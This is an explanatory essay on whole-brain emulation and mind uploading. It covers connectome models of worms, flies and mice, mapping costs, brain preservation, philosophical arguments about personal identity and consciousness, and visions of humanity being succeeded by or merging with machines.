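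The wiring is also only part of the system. Worm neurons release more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, small molecules that can affect distant cells without a synapse. One team activated neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring map didn't predict, partly because of neuropeptides. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm model includes them yet.

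Another approach is to train an artificial neural network on recordings of neural activity, without modelling the biology. Networks trained on data from 284 worms predicted neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the network would still simulate only average worm activity, without a body.

### What the fly's wiring can predict

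FlyWire, a project led from Princeton, published the first complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. The female fly's brain had about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting it.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model with few additions. Each simulated neuron has the same settings. It adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant, and is positive if the sending neuron probably excites others or negative if it probably inhibits them. The team set the constant so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron that extends its mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

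They then activated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 cases. It also suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, and experiments supported this. A separate model of the fly's visual system, with about 45,000 neurons, learned to detect motion, and its neurons came to respond most strongly to the same directions of motion as the real cells.

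This is good evidence that wiring alone determines a lot of what a fly's brain does. But the 164 cases came mainly from feeding and grooming, two circuits that biologists already knew well. The simulated neurons stay silent until stimulated, and they never learn. Shiu is one of Zanichelli's co-authors, so their account of the model is not independent.

Success with flies may not carry over to people. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines their function, whereas the function of a mammal's cortex depends more on learning. The learned part matters most for uploading because it includes a person's memories.

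### The fly that was said to be uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body.

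Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model responds, and the activity of a few output neurons determines whether the body goes forward, turns, grooms or feeds. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon used only a handful. The model's visual system was running but had little effect on what the virtual fly did.

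Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with a "digital sphinx". Her team connected a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained another network to translate between the two, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. Shiu partly accepted the criticism, saying that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy".

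The sphinx shows that realistic walking isn't evidence of a realistic brain when a trained controller moves the legs. It doesn't undermine Shiu's earlier results, which he obtained without a body or a trained controller. A fair test of Eon's fly would replace its wiring with a random network of the same size. If the random version also found the food and groomed itself, the fly's wiring would have contributed little to these behaviors.

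In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published an even larger map, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* in the journal *Cell*. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*. Within days, people were posting videos of "fly brains" playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." He looked for the source code and found that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on one song and made little use of what it saw.

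The nerve cord should still make better models possible, because Eon had to invent the link between brain and muscles. In a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord published in June, the neurons that move a body part get their strongest input from sensors in the same part, and the central brain has only a weak influence, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Sandberg and Bostrom had assumed that an emulation would need the brain and only some parts of the body, but in flies, at least, much of the control of movement seems to lie outside the brain.

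### What a wiring map leaves out

A map of neurons and synapses lacks several things that a faithful emulation would probably need:

- **Strength.** The map shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes. Suppose that one neuron excites a cell through ten synapses and another inhibits it through five. The map suggests that excitation wins, but if the inhibitory synapses are three times as strong, inhibition wins by 15 to 10.
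- **The character of each neuron.** Neurons differ in their ion channels, the pores that control their voltage, so the same input can make one fire and leave another silent.
- **Chemical signalling.** Hormones and other chemicals change how whole circuits behave. A hungry fly often seeks cooler places than a well-fed one, although its wiring is the same.
- **Gap junctions.** Electron microscope images often miss these electrical links, and Shiu's model has none.
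- **Learning rules.** A map records the connections at one moment, not how they would change with experience.

Researchers can recover some of this by switching neurons on and seeing which others respond. A fly has about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01 per cent of them share a synapse, which cuts the number worth testing to about two million. Testing only those pairs assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, but the worm's neuropeptides show that this isn't always true.

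Nobody can do the same for a whole mammal. No method has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm, and the best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons in the cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose measuring everything in small animals, learning from them how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and applying those rules to larger brains. Expansion microscopy might help, because it swells the tissue until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope and preserves labels that show which proteins are present. The plan depends on whether rules learned from flies and fish also hold in people, which researchers can test only partly before they have a human emulation.

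### From fly to mouse to human

The mouse map, which the MICrONS project published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is slightly fewer neurons than a fly's brain has, but about ten times as many synapses. People have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons. Before slicing the brain, the team recorded the activity of tens of thousands of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos. An artificial network trained on recordings like these could predict how neurons would respond to new kinds of video. But it learned from the neurons' activity, so its success doesn't show that anyone could predict that activity from the wiring.

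A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly's, and a human brain has about 86 billion. The table applies present rates to all three brains.

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Correcting the map, at FlyWire's rate | 33 person-years | 16,500 person-years | 20 million person-years |
| Whole map, at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
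| Images, at 10-nanometre resolution | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on young zebrafish cost $100 per neuron, compared with $16,500 for the original worm map in today's money. The zebrafish figure may be too low for mammals, whose neurons are larger and more complicated. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, which put the cost of a mouse map at $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human corrections. The total is about $100 to $300 per neuron.

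Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require the cost per neuron to fall 8,600-fold, from $100 to about one cent. It fell 165-fold in the past 40 years. At that average pace, an 8,600-fold drop would take about 70 years.

AI could greatly shorten the wait, because almost all of the Wellcome estimate is for human labour. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest software has cut the cost of corrections to about that of imaging. But the Wellcome plan needed 20 electron microscopes running for five years, or 100 microscope-years, just to image one mouse brain. A human brain would produce 2,000 to 2,800 times as much data, so it would need at least 200,000 microscope-years. Finishing in five years would take at least 40,000 microscopes. At the mouse rate, the imaging alone would cost at least $400 billion.

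Running the model looks easier. If a mouse emulation tracks only spikes or a few compartments per neuron, one modern AI chip can do the calculations fast enough, but the emulation would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. The largest chips have 288 gigabytes, so the model would fit on about four to seven of them. Some groups have run simulations with about as many neurons as a human brain. They had to make up the connections between the neurons, so these simulations test the computers and do not reproduce any real person's brain.

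The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that faithful emulation of animals with under a million neurons, such as flies and bees, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "a few decades away". The estimate for small animals is easier to believe, since maps of their brains already exist or soon will. The human estimate relies on much cheaper imaging and on rules for inferring what a neuron does from its structure. Faster AI research could help with both, though it can't speed up microscopes by itself. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so extra money and staff could also make a large difference.

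### Preserving brains for later

People who expect to die before scanning is ready could have their brains preserved, as George Martin proposed in 1971. Ordinary freezing forms ice crystals that tear cells apart. In a newer method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians first pump a fixative through the blood vessels to lock the proteins in place. They then add a kind of antifreeze, so that the brain can be cooled to about −135 °C and turn glassy without forming ice. The method won prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018, after judges examined samples under electron microscopes and found the synapses well preserved.

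Nectome, an American start-up, set out to develop the method for people. In 2018 it was taking refundable deposits of $10,000 for a waiting list. The fixative is lethal and works best if it reaches the brain before blood stops flowing, so the company planned to use it on terminally ill customers under assisted-dying laws. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped working with Nectome that spring after neuroscientists criticised the idea.

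The prizes show that the method can preserve the wiring of a large brain. Electron microscopy supports this too, since every such map described here began with chemically fixed tissue. But the preserved brain may not hold everything an emulation needs. Fixation stops all electrical activity, so anyone who later scans the brain will have to infer the strength of its synapses and the properties of its neurons from what remains, and nobody can yet do that reliably, even for a worm.

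Researchers could use flies to test whether memories survive brain preservation in a readable form, long before they can emulate a person. They could train each fly to avoid one of two smells, preserve and map the flies' brains, and ask a second team to work out from the maps alone which smell each fly had learned to avoid. If the second team succeeded, it would show that at least one kind of memory survives in a readable form. If it failed, the memory might be gone, or the team might not yet know where to look. A customer of Nectome would then be betting that the memory was still there, and that someone would keep the brain cold until researchers could find out.

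## Would a person survive uploading or merger?

A perfect copy of a person's brain might remember that person's life and still be someone else. In a 2020 survey, more than half of the philosophers who answered a question about uploading said that it would be death. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person. Merger raises the same questions even without uploading, because someone who adds enough machinery to their brain may gradually become a different person.

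### Pattern or body

Moravec held that a person is a pattern and that "the rest is mere jelly". In his essay on dualism, he contrasted this view, pattern identity, with what he called body identity, the view that a person is the particular stuff of a human body. Under body identity, a scan that destroys the brain kills the person, and the upload is a "self-deluded imposter".

To separate body identity from pattern identity, Moravec imagined a matter transmitter that works like a fax machine. It scans a traveller, knocking the atoms out of place one by one, and sends a description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. The process kills the traveller if body identity is right, but the traveller arrives safely if pattern identity is right, and arrives in both places if two receivers pick up the signal. Moravec compared a person to the sentence "I am not jelly", which is still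 one message however many books contain it.

But people change, unlike printed sentences. Moravec accepted that two running copies would soon diverge into two people. He concluded that destroying one of them as soon as the copy arrives kills nobody, but destroying one a year later is murder. The loss grows with time, so someone who dies the day after making a backup loses only a day.

Hardly anyone defends the crudest form of body identity, since the body constantly replaces its molecules. More plausible versions say that a person survives as long as the same living brain or organism does. Zanichelli and colleagues report the argument that people can lose limbs, organs and even retinas without losing their core memories or identity. This supports the view that the brain matters more than the rest of the body, but not the view that the pattern could survive without the brain.

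Moravec followed his view to some odd implications. He thought a person would remain intact even if a mathematician rewrote their uploaded mind's program into an unrecognizable but equivalent form. He then asked whether a person described in a book might exist in the thoughts of a superintelligent reader, or even with no reader at all, because the description already implies everything the person would go on to feel. He declined to take this further. If it were true, nobody would need to upload, since their future experiences would exist whether or not a computer ran them. A defender of pattern identity would do better to require that the process actually run.

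### The original left alive

Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, sorts uploading proposals by what happens to the original brain.

| Kind of uploading | What happens |
|---|---|
| Destructive | Technicians freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer and load the results into a computer |
| Gradual | Tiny devices learn to imitate the brain's neurons and replace them one at a time |
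| Nondestructive | A scanner records the brain in detail and leaves it unharmed |
| Reconstructive | Somebody rebuilds the mind from records, perhaps long after the brain has gone |

The nondestructive kind causes the most trouble for optimists. Suppose that a laboratory uploads Dave yesterday and leaves his body alone. Today there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, because BioDave simply is Dave. Chalmers turns this into an argument:

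1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

One response is to reject the second premise, as "closest continuer" theories do. They hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave no longer exists. But whether Dave survives as DigiDave then depends on events that have nothing to do with DigiDave, such as whether a technician remembers to destroy the old brain.

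Rejecting the first premise is also awkward. If both beings are Dave, they must be the same person, even though one may be eating lunch while the other explores a virtual city.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit offered a different solution in 1984. He considered a surgeon who puts the two halves of a brain into separate bodies, where both go on thinking and remembering. The patient can't be identical to both people. Yet if only one half had survived, most of us would say that the patient had lived, and it would be strange if the survival of the other half meant that the patient had died. Parfit concluded that what matters is a relation he called R, rather than identity. R consists of psychological links such as memory and intention, and a person can have that relation to two successors at once. Dave can therefore survive as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either.

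Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply, but it doesn't settle which of them would keep Dave's property, and it offers little comfort to BioDave. Suppose that an hour after the scan, a clerk tells BioDave that the laboratory should have destroyed his body and asks him to come back so that it can. On Moravec's account, he would lose only an hour of memories. Moravec expected people to panic anyway and called this a hangover from an evolutionary past in which everyone had only one copy. But a fear can be a product of evolution and still be sensible, as the fear of heights is. Before the scan, Dave could look forward to both futures. An hour after it, BioDave can't expect to experience anything that DigiDave goes on to enjoy, so someone can accept Parfit's argument for uploading and still call destroying BioDave's body a killing.

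### Replacing Dave one per cent at a time

Chalmers sets a second argument against the first. In it, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly the same job. Dave's brain has 86 billion neurons, so the surgeons would have to replace about 330 a second for more than eight years. Let Dave*ₙ* be the person after *n* months.

1. For every *n* below 100, Dave*ₙ*₊₁ is the same person as Dave*ₙ*.
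2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is Dave.

The first premise is that changing 1 per cent of a brain doesn't change who somebody is. The second applies a rule of logic a hundred times: if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. If the steps are shrunk to a single neuron, anyone who doubts the first premise would have to say that losing one particular neuron could kill a person. Neurons die all the time, so this might already have happened to any of us.

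Step-by-step arguments like this can mislead. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but removing enough of them does. Survival might likewise come in degrees, so that Dave₅₀ is only half Dave and the surgeons are slowly killing him. Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains would then be slowly killing us too. This reply is less convincing to someone who thinks a person is a living organism. A neuron remains the same living cell as its molecules are replaced, whereas the surgeons replace the whole cell with something that was never alive.

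Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives replacement over years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive it over hours. He could stay awake throughout, and Chalmers adds a further argument for that case:

1. Replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt consciousness from one moment to the next.
2. If nothing interrupts it from moment to moment, it is continuous over the whole procedure.
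3. If it is continuous, there is a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end.
4. If there is a single stream, the original person survives.

The replacement can be shortened from hours to minutes to seconds, until the machine replaces the whole brain at once. This is instant destructive uploading, which a person would not survive according to the BioDave argument, so the two arguments can't both be sound.

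A pessimist can answer that a person survives gradual replacement because of the stages in which the brain is only partly replaced. Many people likewise think that the ship of Theseus remains the same ship if its planks are replaced one by one, but that a duplicate built from scratch would be a new ship. Chalmers thinks this is the pessimist's best reply, but he doubts that ships are a good guide, because whether a ship is still the same one is partly a matter of words.

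The ship of Theseus is also a problem for anyone who thinks gradual replacement is safe. In an old variation on the puzzle, somebody collects the discarded planks and rebuilds the ship. Suppose that surgeons upload Dave over ten hours, keep every neuron they remove alive, and reassemble the neurons in a second skull. There are again two Daves, one with the unbroken stream of consciousness and one with the original brain. Wiley and Koene reject the common belief that gradual replacement preserves identity and copying doesn't in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015). Both men work for organisations that promote brain preservation or uploading, so they want copying to count as survival, but they identify a real problem. The advantage of gradual replacement may be that it keeps the stream of consciousness unbroken, but patients survive general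 anaesthesia, which breaks the stream.

Chalmers would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading. He is "reasonably confident" that a person would survive gradual uploading and sure that it is the safest kind.

### Would the upload feel anything?

The discussion so far has assumed that Dave's replacement parts would keep him conscious. Biological theorists deny that they could, because they think only living systems can have experiences. Functionalists think any system with the right causal organisation can have them, whatever its material. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He says that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but that neurons pose the same problem.

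A computer simulation keeps some properties of the original and loses others. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer does compute. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argued that consciousness, like computing, is a property a simulation would keep. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He again imagined replacing a brain bit by bit, this time supposing for the sake of argument that the final, all-silicon system feels nothing, and asked what would have happened to its experience during the replacement.

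- Consciousness might vanish suddenly. In that case, swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, would switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers knows of no basic law of nature with a jump like that.
- Consciousness might fade. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching basketball. Because the chips do exactly what the neurons did, Joe raves about the bright red and yellow uniforms, though he sees only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains of a deafening crowd that he experiences as a distant rumble. He is rational and healthy, and he is wrong about everything he feels.

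Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes consciousness would probably stay. He says openly that this isn't a proof.

The argument depends on how strange it would be for Joe to be so wrong about his own experience. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, though Chalmers can reply that their brains are malfunctioning and Joe's isn't. A more serious difficulty is that every being we know to be a good judge of its own experience has a living brain, and the two sides disagree about whether someone with a brain made partly of chips would judge as well.

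Joe's own reports are also no evidence of what he experiences, since the setup guarantees that he would say the same things whether his experience was vivid, faint or absent. This undermines the button test in Moravec's operation, because a program with matching outputs would make the patient report no change even if their experience had gone. Chalmers expects that people whose friends and relatives have uploaded will stop doubting that uploads are conscious. He may be right, but they would be relying on the same kind of evidence.

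Biological views of consciousness have gained ground recently. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, challenges the assumption that computation is enough and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes computational functionalism as the dominant view of recent decades and suggests that biology could help identify which kinds of information processing matter for consciousness.

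Other critics object that functionalists focus too much on neurons firing and ignore the brain's other activity. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that this objection may be weaker than it sounds. If the brain's chemistry matters because it affects how the brain processes information, a more detailed emulation could include it, but no program would be enough if what matters is the physical chemicals themselves.

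Uploading could also fail even if Chalmers is right about organisation. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have the necessary organisation. The principle implies that a perfect silicon duplicate would be conscious, but not that anybody could make one.

### Preserved brains and old letters

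People who preserve their brains face these questions first, because they can leave instructions. If doctors could revive the brain itself, Chalmers thinks it would be like waking from a long coma. If technicians scan and upload it instead, an optimist about destructive uploading will expect to wake up and a pessimist won't. Technicians might even run several uploads from better and better scans and then revive the brain. The pessimist would then say that only the revived patient was the original.

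In reconstructive uploading, a superintelligent AI might recreate a person without a preserved brain, using medical scans, genes, videos, writings and other people's memories. Chalmers plans to write about uploading so that future minds will be tempted to reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong". He also asks whether a duplicate of Einstein made in this way would be Einstein. The answer depends as much on the quality of the records as on the philosophy. Many slightly different minds could have written Einstein's letters, and if an AI built ten of them, no one could tell from the letters which one was Einstein.

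### What the surveys found

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers from around the world, about 1,000 answered the question on uploading, and nearly 1,600 answered a related one on a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter.

| | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digital emulation replaces the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| A teletransporter rebuilds the body from new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

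The teletransporter produces a living brain, so doubts about conscious machines may account for much of the difference. They can't account for all the pessimism, since more respondents chose death than survival for the teletransporter as well. About 44 per cent favoured a psychological view of personal identity, the kind closest to Moravec's, and 19 per cent a biological one. Many philosophers with a psychological view must therefore still doubt that an upload would be the same person. In the 2009 survey, which didn't ask about uploading, 67 per cent of those with a psychological view said that a person would survive the teletransporter, compared with 12 per cent of those with a biological view.

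People who work on preserving bodies and brains are far more hopeful. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 of them whether an ideal brain emulation would be a genuine revival. Sixteen at least leaned towards yes and five towards no. McKenzie and colleagues warn that such people are likely to be optimists, and that so few answers would give an imprecise result even from a random sample. The paper also cites a 2023 survey in which about half of cryonicists, people who want to be frozen after death, felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

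In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 per cent of respondents claimed to care as much about the person they would be 200 years after destructive uploading as about themselves today. It expressed bafflement at this and asked whether they would really accept a 1 per cent chance of dying now as readily as a 1 per cent chance of that distant upload dying.

Asking the first uploads whether they survived won't settle the argument. One of the 22 practitioners observed that "identity is as identity does": a faithful emulation would keep the original person's view of uploading, so an enthusiast's would be enthusiastic about having survived and a sceptic's would wake up upset.

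### Merging without uploading

An implant that only reads signals leaves its user's mind much as it was, but the devices that Musk and Kurzweil hope for would take part in thinking, which raises the question of survival. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider, an American philosopher, describes someone who adds a chip to improve their working memory, adds another years later to connect to the internet, and keeps going. She asks, "At what point will you even be you?" Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes her warning that people who enhance themselves radically may, "unbeknownst to them, end their life in the process", even if the chips keep them conscious.

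Nobody would notice, because the person who remained would have the old memories and would feel as though they had been there all along. As with Joe, their sincere claim to be the same person would not prove that they were.

One reply is that growing up also changes people greatly. Few adults remember much from before the age of four, and nearly all their tastes, abilities and beliefs have changed since, but we don't usually think that the four-year-old has died. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives even if their whole mind is changed, provided it happens one component at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the last. Kurzweil, in the same Fortune feature, says that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". That may explain why enhanced people would still count as human, but it doesn't show that they would be the same people, since a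 different human could fit the definition equally well.

Many small upgrades can add up to a large change. Suppose that each upgrade keeps 95 per cent of a person's memories, tastes and habits. After 20 upgrades, 36 per cent of the originals would remain, and after 100 only 0.6 per cent, although no step was more drastic than any other. Adults also keep little of what they remembered, liked and did at the age of four, so someone who thinks the upgraded person has died needs to explain why growing up doesn't kill the four-year-old.

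Children change over decades, largely through their own experiences, whereas a company might install new preferences in an afternoon. Growing up therefore shows that a person can survive a large change, but not that every way of making it is safe. A cautious user could space out the upgrades, keep them reversible, and refuse any that would change what they cared about.

Merger has its own version of the BioDave and DigiDave problem. In Kurzweil's forecast, artificial neurons in the cloud end up doing nearly all of a person's thinking. When the biological brain dies, someone who holds a biological view of identity will say that the person has died and left a program behind, while someone who holds a pattern view will say that most of the person is still there. But the pattern view also implies that cancelling the cloud service while the brain was healthy would have destroyed most of the person.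 If the cloud part is a general model that serves millions of other customers, it is also hard to say how much of the pattern ever belonged to that person.

### Vinge's thimble of dye

In his 1993 essay, Vinge doubted that anyone could live for ever as the same person, even if every technical problem were solved. He argued that a mind that stayed the same size would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. To live indefinitely, the mind would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling a vastly greater mind could have with the one it used to be.

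The first half of the dilemma is less certain than the second. A mind with a fixed memory could keep making room for new experiences by forgetting old ones. If it held a century of memories, then in the year 10,000 it would remember nothing from before about 9,900, and it might find life fresh even while repeating what its earlier selves had done. But forgetting would remove the original person as surely as growth would. Moravec had also concluded that an immortal "cannot hope to survive unchanged".

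In his conversation with Kelly, Vinge said that he dreamed of being much smarter and living for ever, but that anyone who spelled this out precisely might find themselves describing hell. He said a creature a million or a billion times greater than its original self would resemble that self about as much as an adult resembles the fertilised egg they came from. He compared a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye so dark that it looks black. The dye would turn a bathtub of water quite blue and be just visible in a swimming pool, but towards the end of time it would be as if the thimble had been emptied into the Atlantic.

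All the dye from the thimble remains in the ocean, but it is too dilute to detect. Similarly, a person who kept every memory could still become an undetectable part of what they had turned into. Vinge's problem is therefore harsher than Moravec's, in which people replace their own memories with better ones.

When Vinge said that this was beginning to sound like death, Kelly answered, "No, that sounds like birth." Vinge agreed, but added that it was also the end of Kevin Kelly. Both descriptions fit, because a new being comes into existence and an old one disappears, though nobody dies on a particular day. Parfit's view suggests that Kelly could reasonably look forward to the bathtub but have no personal stake in the ocean, because psychological links are strong between one stage and the next but very weak between the thimble and the ocean.

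## What becomes of the human species in these visions?

Humanity's fate can differ from that of individual people. It has outlived every generation so far, and it could end without violence if people stopped having human children. Writers on the Singularity have described four possible futures for it. Some expect and welcome succession, in which artificial minds replace humans as the leading form of life. Kurzweil thinks humanity will continue in another form by merging with machines. In Vinge's best case, people would become their own successors and treat unaltered humans well. Others want humans to remain human and in charge, and by late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they wanted people to stay in control.

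| | What it values most | What happens to people who decline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession (Moravec) | Culture and intelligence | A comfortable retirement, at least for a time | Competition |
| Merger (Kurzweil) | Minds, whatever they are made of | Protection, but little influence | Individuals choosing upgrades |
| People as their own successors (Vinge) | Knowledge, memory and thought | Kind treatment | Whoever sets the starting conditions |
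| Humans in charge (Joy, and Altman in 2026) | Human self-determination | They live as they choose | Governments, voters or AI companies |

### Machines as heirs

In the preface to *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny" but denied that this meant oblivion. In *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, Krüger (2021) compares the passage to a founding statement for the view that AI should take over from people.

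Moravec welcomed the change because he cared more about culture than about genes. For billions of years, DNA was the only way living things could pass on what worked. Then animals evolved brains that could learn, people taught one another through language, and machines spread knowledge faster still. Moravec argued that once machines matched human minds, culture could "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots". He applied the same standard to other species, and wanted computers to absorb the thoughts of whales and elephants and the genetic information of simpler creatures. He thought only "human chauvinists" would prefer a genetically improved person to a better robot.

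He called the robots our children. Most parents hope their children will outlive and outdo them, but they don't usually expect their children to take their homes and livelihoods while the parents still need them. The comparison also assumes that the robots would have experiences and could therefore enjoy what they inherit, but whether they would have any remains unsettled.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has made a more recent case for succession. In a 2023 talk he said that people should prepare for it and not fear it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that it was inevitable:

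1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first step resembles Vinge's reason for thinking nobody could stop the Singularity. The fourth fits the history between humans and other animals better than it fits human politics, where the cleverest people seldom rule. More importantly, an inevitable event can still be bad. Sutton also told Patel that people could choose whether to see AIs as offspring and feel proud, or as strangers and feel horrified, but that choice would not change what happened to people. He added that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with its being inevitable.

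Moravec was blunter about consent, saying in a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University that progress is "inflicted on people" in the same way as natural evolution. But unlike natural evolution, AI development depends on identifiable people who decide to build each new system and could decide otherwise.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes him as arguing that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, but the words are from the physicist Max Tegmark's summary of an argument between Page and Musk at a party. Tegmark also reported that Page called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans. The charge has some force, because a digital mind that could suffer would deserve moral concern. But people can accept that digital minds matter as much as they do and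 still object to being replaced by them.

### Retirement on Earth

Moravec didn't expect people to disappear as soon as machines overtook them. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes a long retirement for the whole "original-model human race":

- Robots do nearly all the work. Governments tax the robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth.
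- Robots never get the vote. Human voters require companies to build an elaborate version of Asimov's laws into the minds that run them, and law-abiding companies suppress any that go wrong.
- People may improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wants more must give up their legal status as a human, their pension and their vote, and leave the Earth. In return, they receive enough money to set up home in space.

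Under these rules, people who decline to transform themselves keep the planet. Moravec feared that transformed people might otherwise "trample" it, deliberately or by accident. He also suggested that voters might let an emigrant leave behind one copy of themselves, altered to prefer staying.

Moravec himself described a weakness in the plan. Voters are supposed to control the companies, but the companies would shape what voters want. To win customers, they would build ever better models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". The Futurist (1999) reported that by the time of his next book, *Robot*, Moravec was musing that humans might end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

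More recently, he seems to have lost confidence in the built-in laws. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview with him, says he had expected people to program advanced AI piece by piece, whereas modern neural networks learn their abilities from data. He concludes that people can't constrain such systems and will have to make way for them. If the summary is accurate, he still expects machines to succeed humans, but without the safeguards that would have made humanity's retirement secure.

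Vinge's best case was his answer to what people would ask for if they could have their "most extravagant hopes". The new beings would once have been human, and he hoped that knowing their roots would temper any injustice. People who remained unaltered might even get "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Moravec's retired voters could also have only the appearance of control, without knowing it.

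Vinge didn't claim that this future would be good in any ordinary sense. He thought people's ideas of good and evil assumed separate minds that communicate slowly, whereas the new minds would merge and divide. He wrote that much of what people value, including knowledge, memory and thought, "need never be lost", but he didn't list bodies or separate selves.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2099 people who refused neural implants would be unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with those who had them. They would be a small, protected minority. Nobody would force them to upgrade, but the choice is less free once most other people have done so. No law requires people to own a smartphone, yet those without one can find it hard to park a car or use a bank.

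Krüger groups Kurzweil with Moravec as writers who promote replacing humans with AI, and separates both from transhumanists, who care mainly about what people can become. Kurzweil would reject this grouping, since he counts the merged beings as human. The disagreement is partly about words. If humanity's descendants had no human genes, brains or bodies, a biologist would say the species had ended, while Kurzweil would say it had grown. But both could agree that the remaining biological humans would depend on the goodwill of much more powerful minds.

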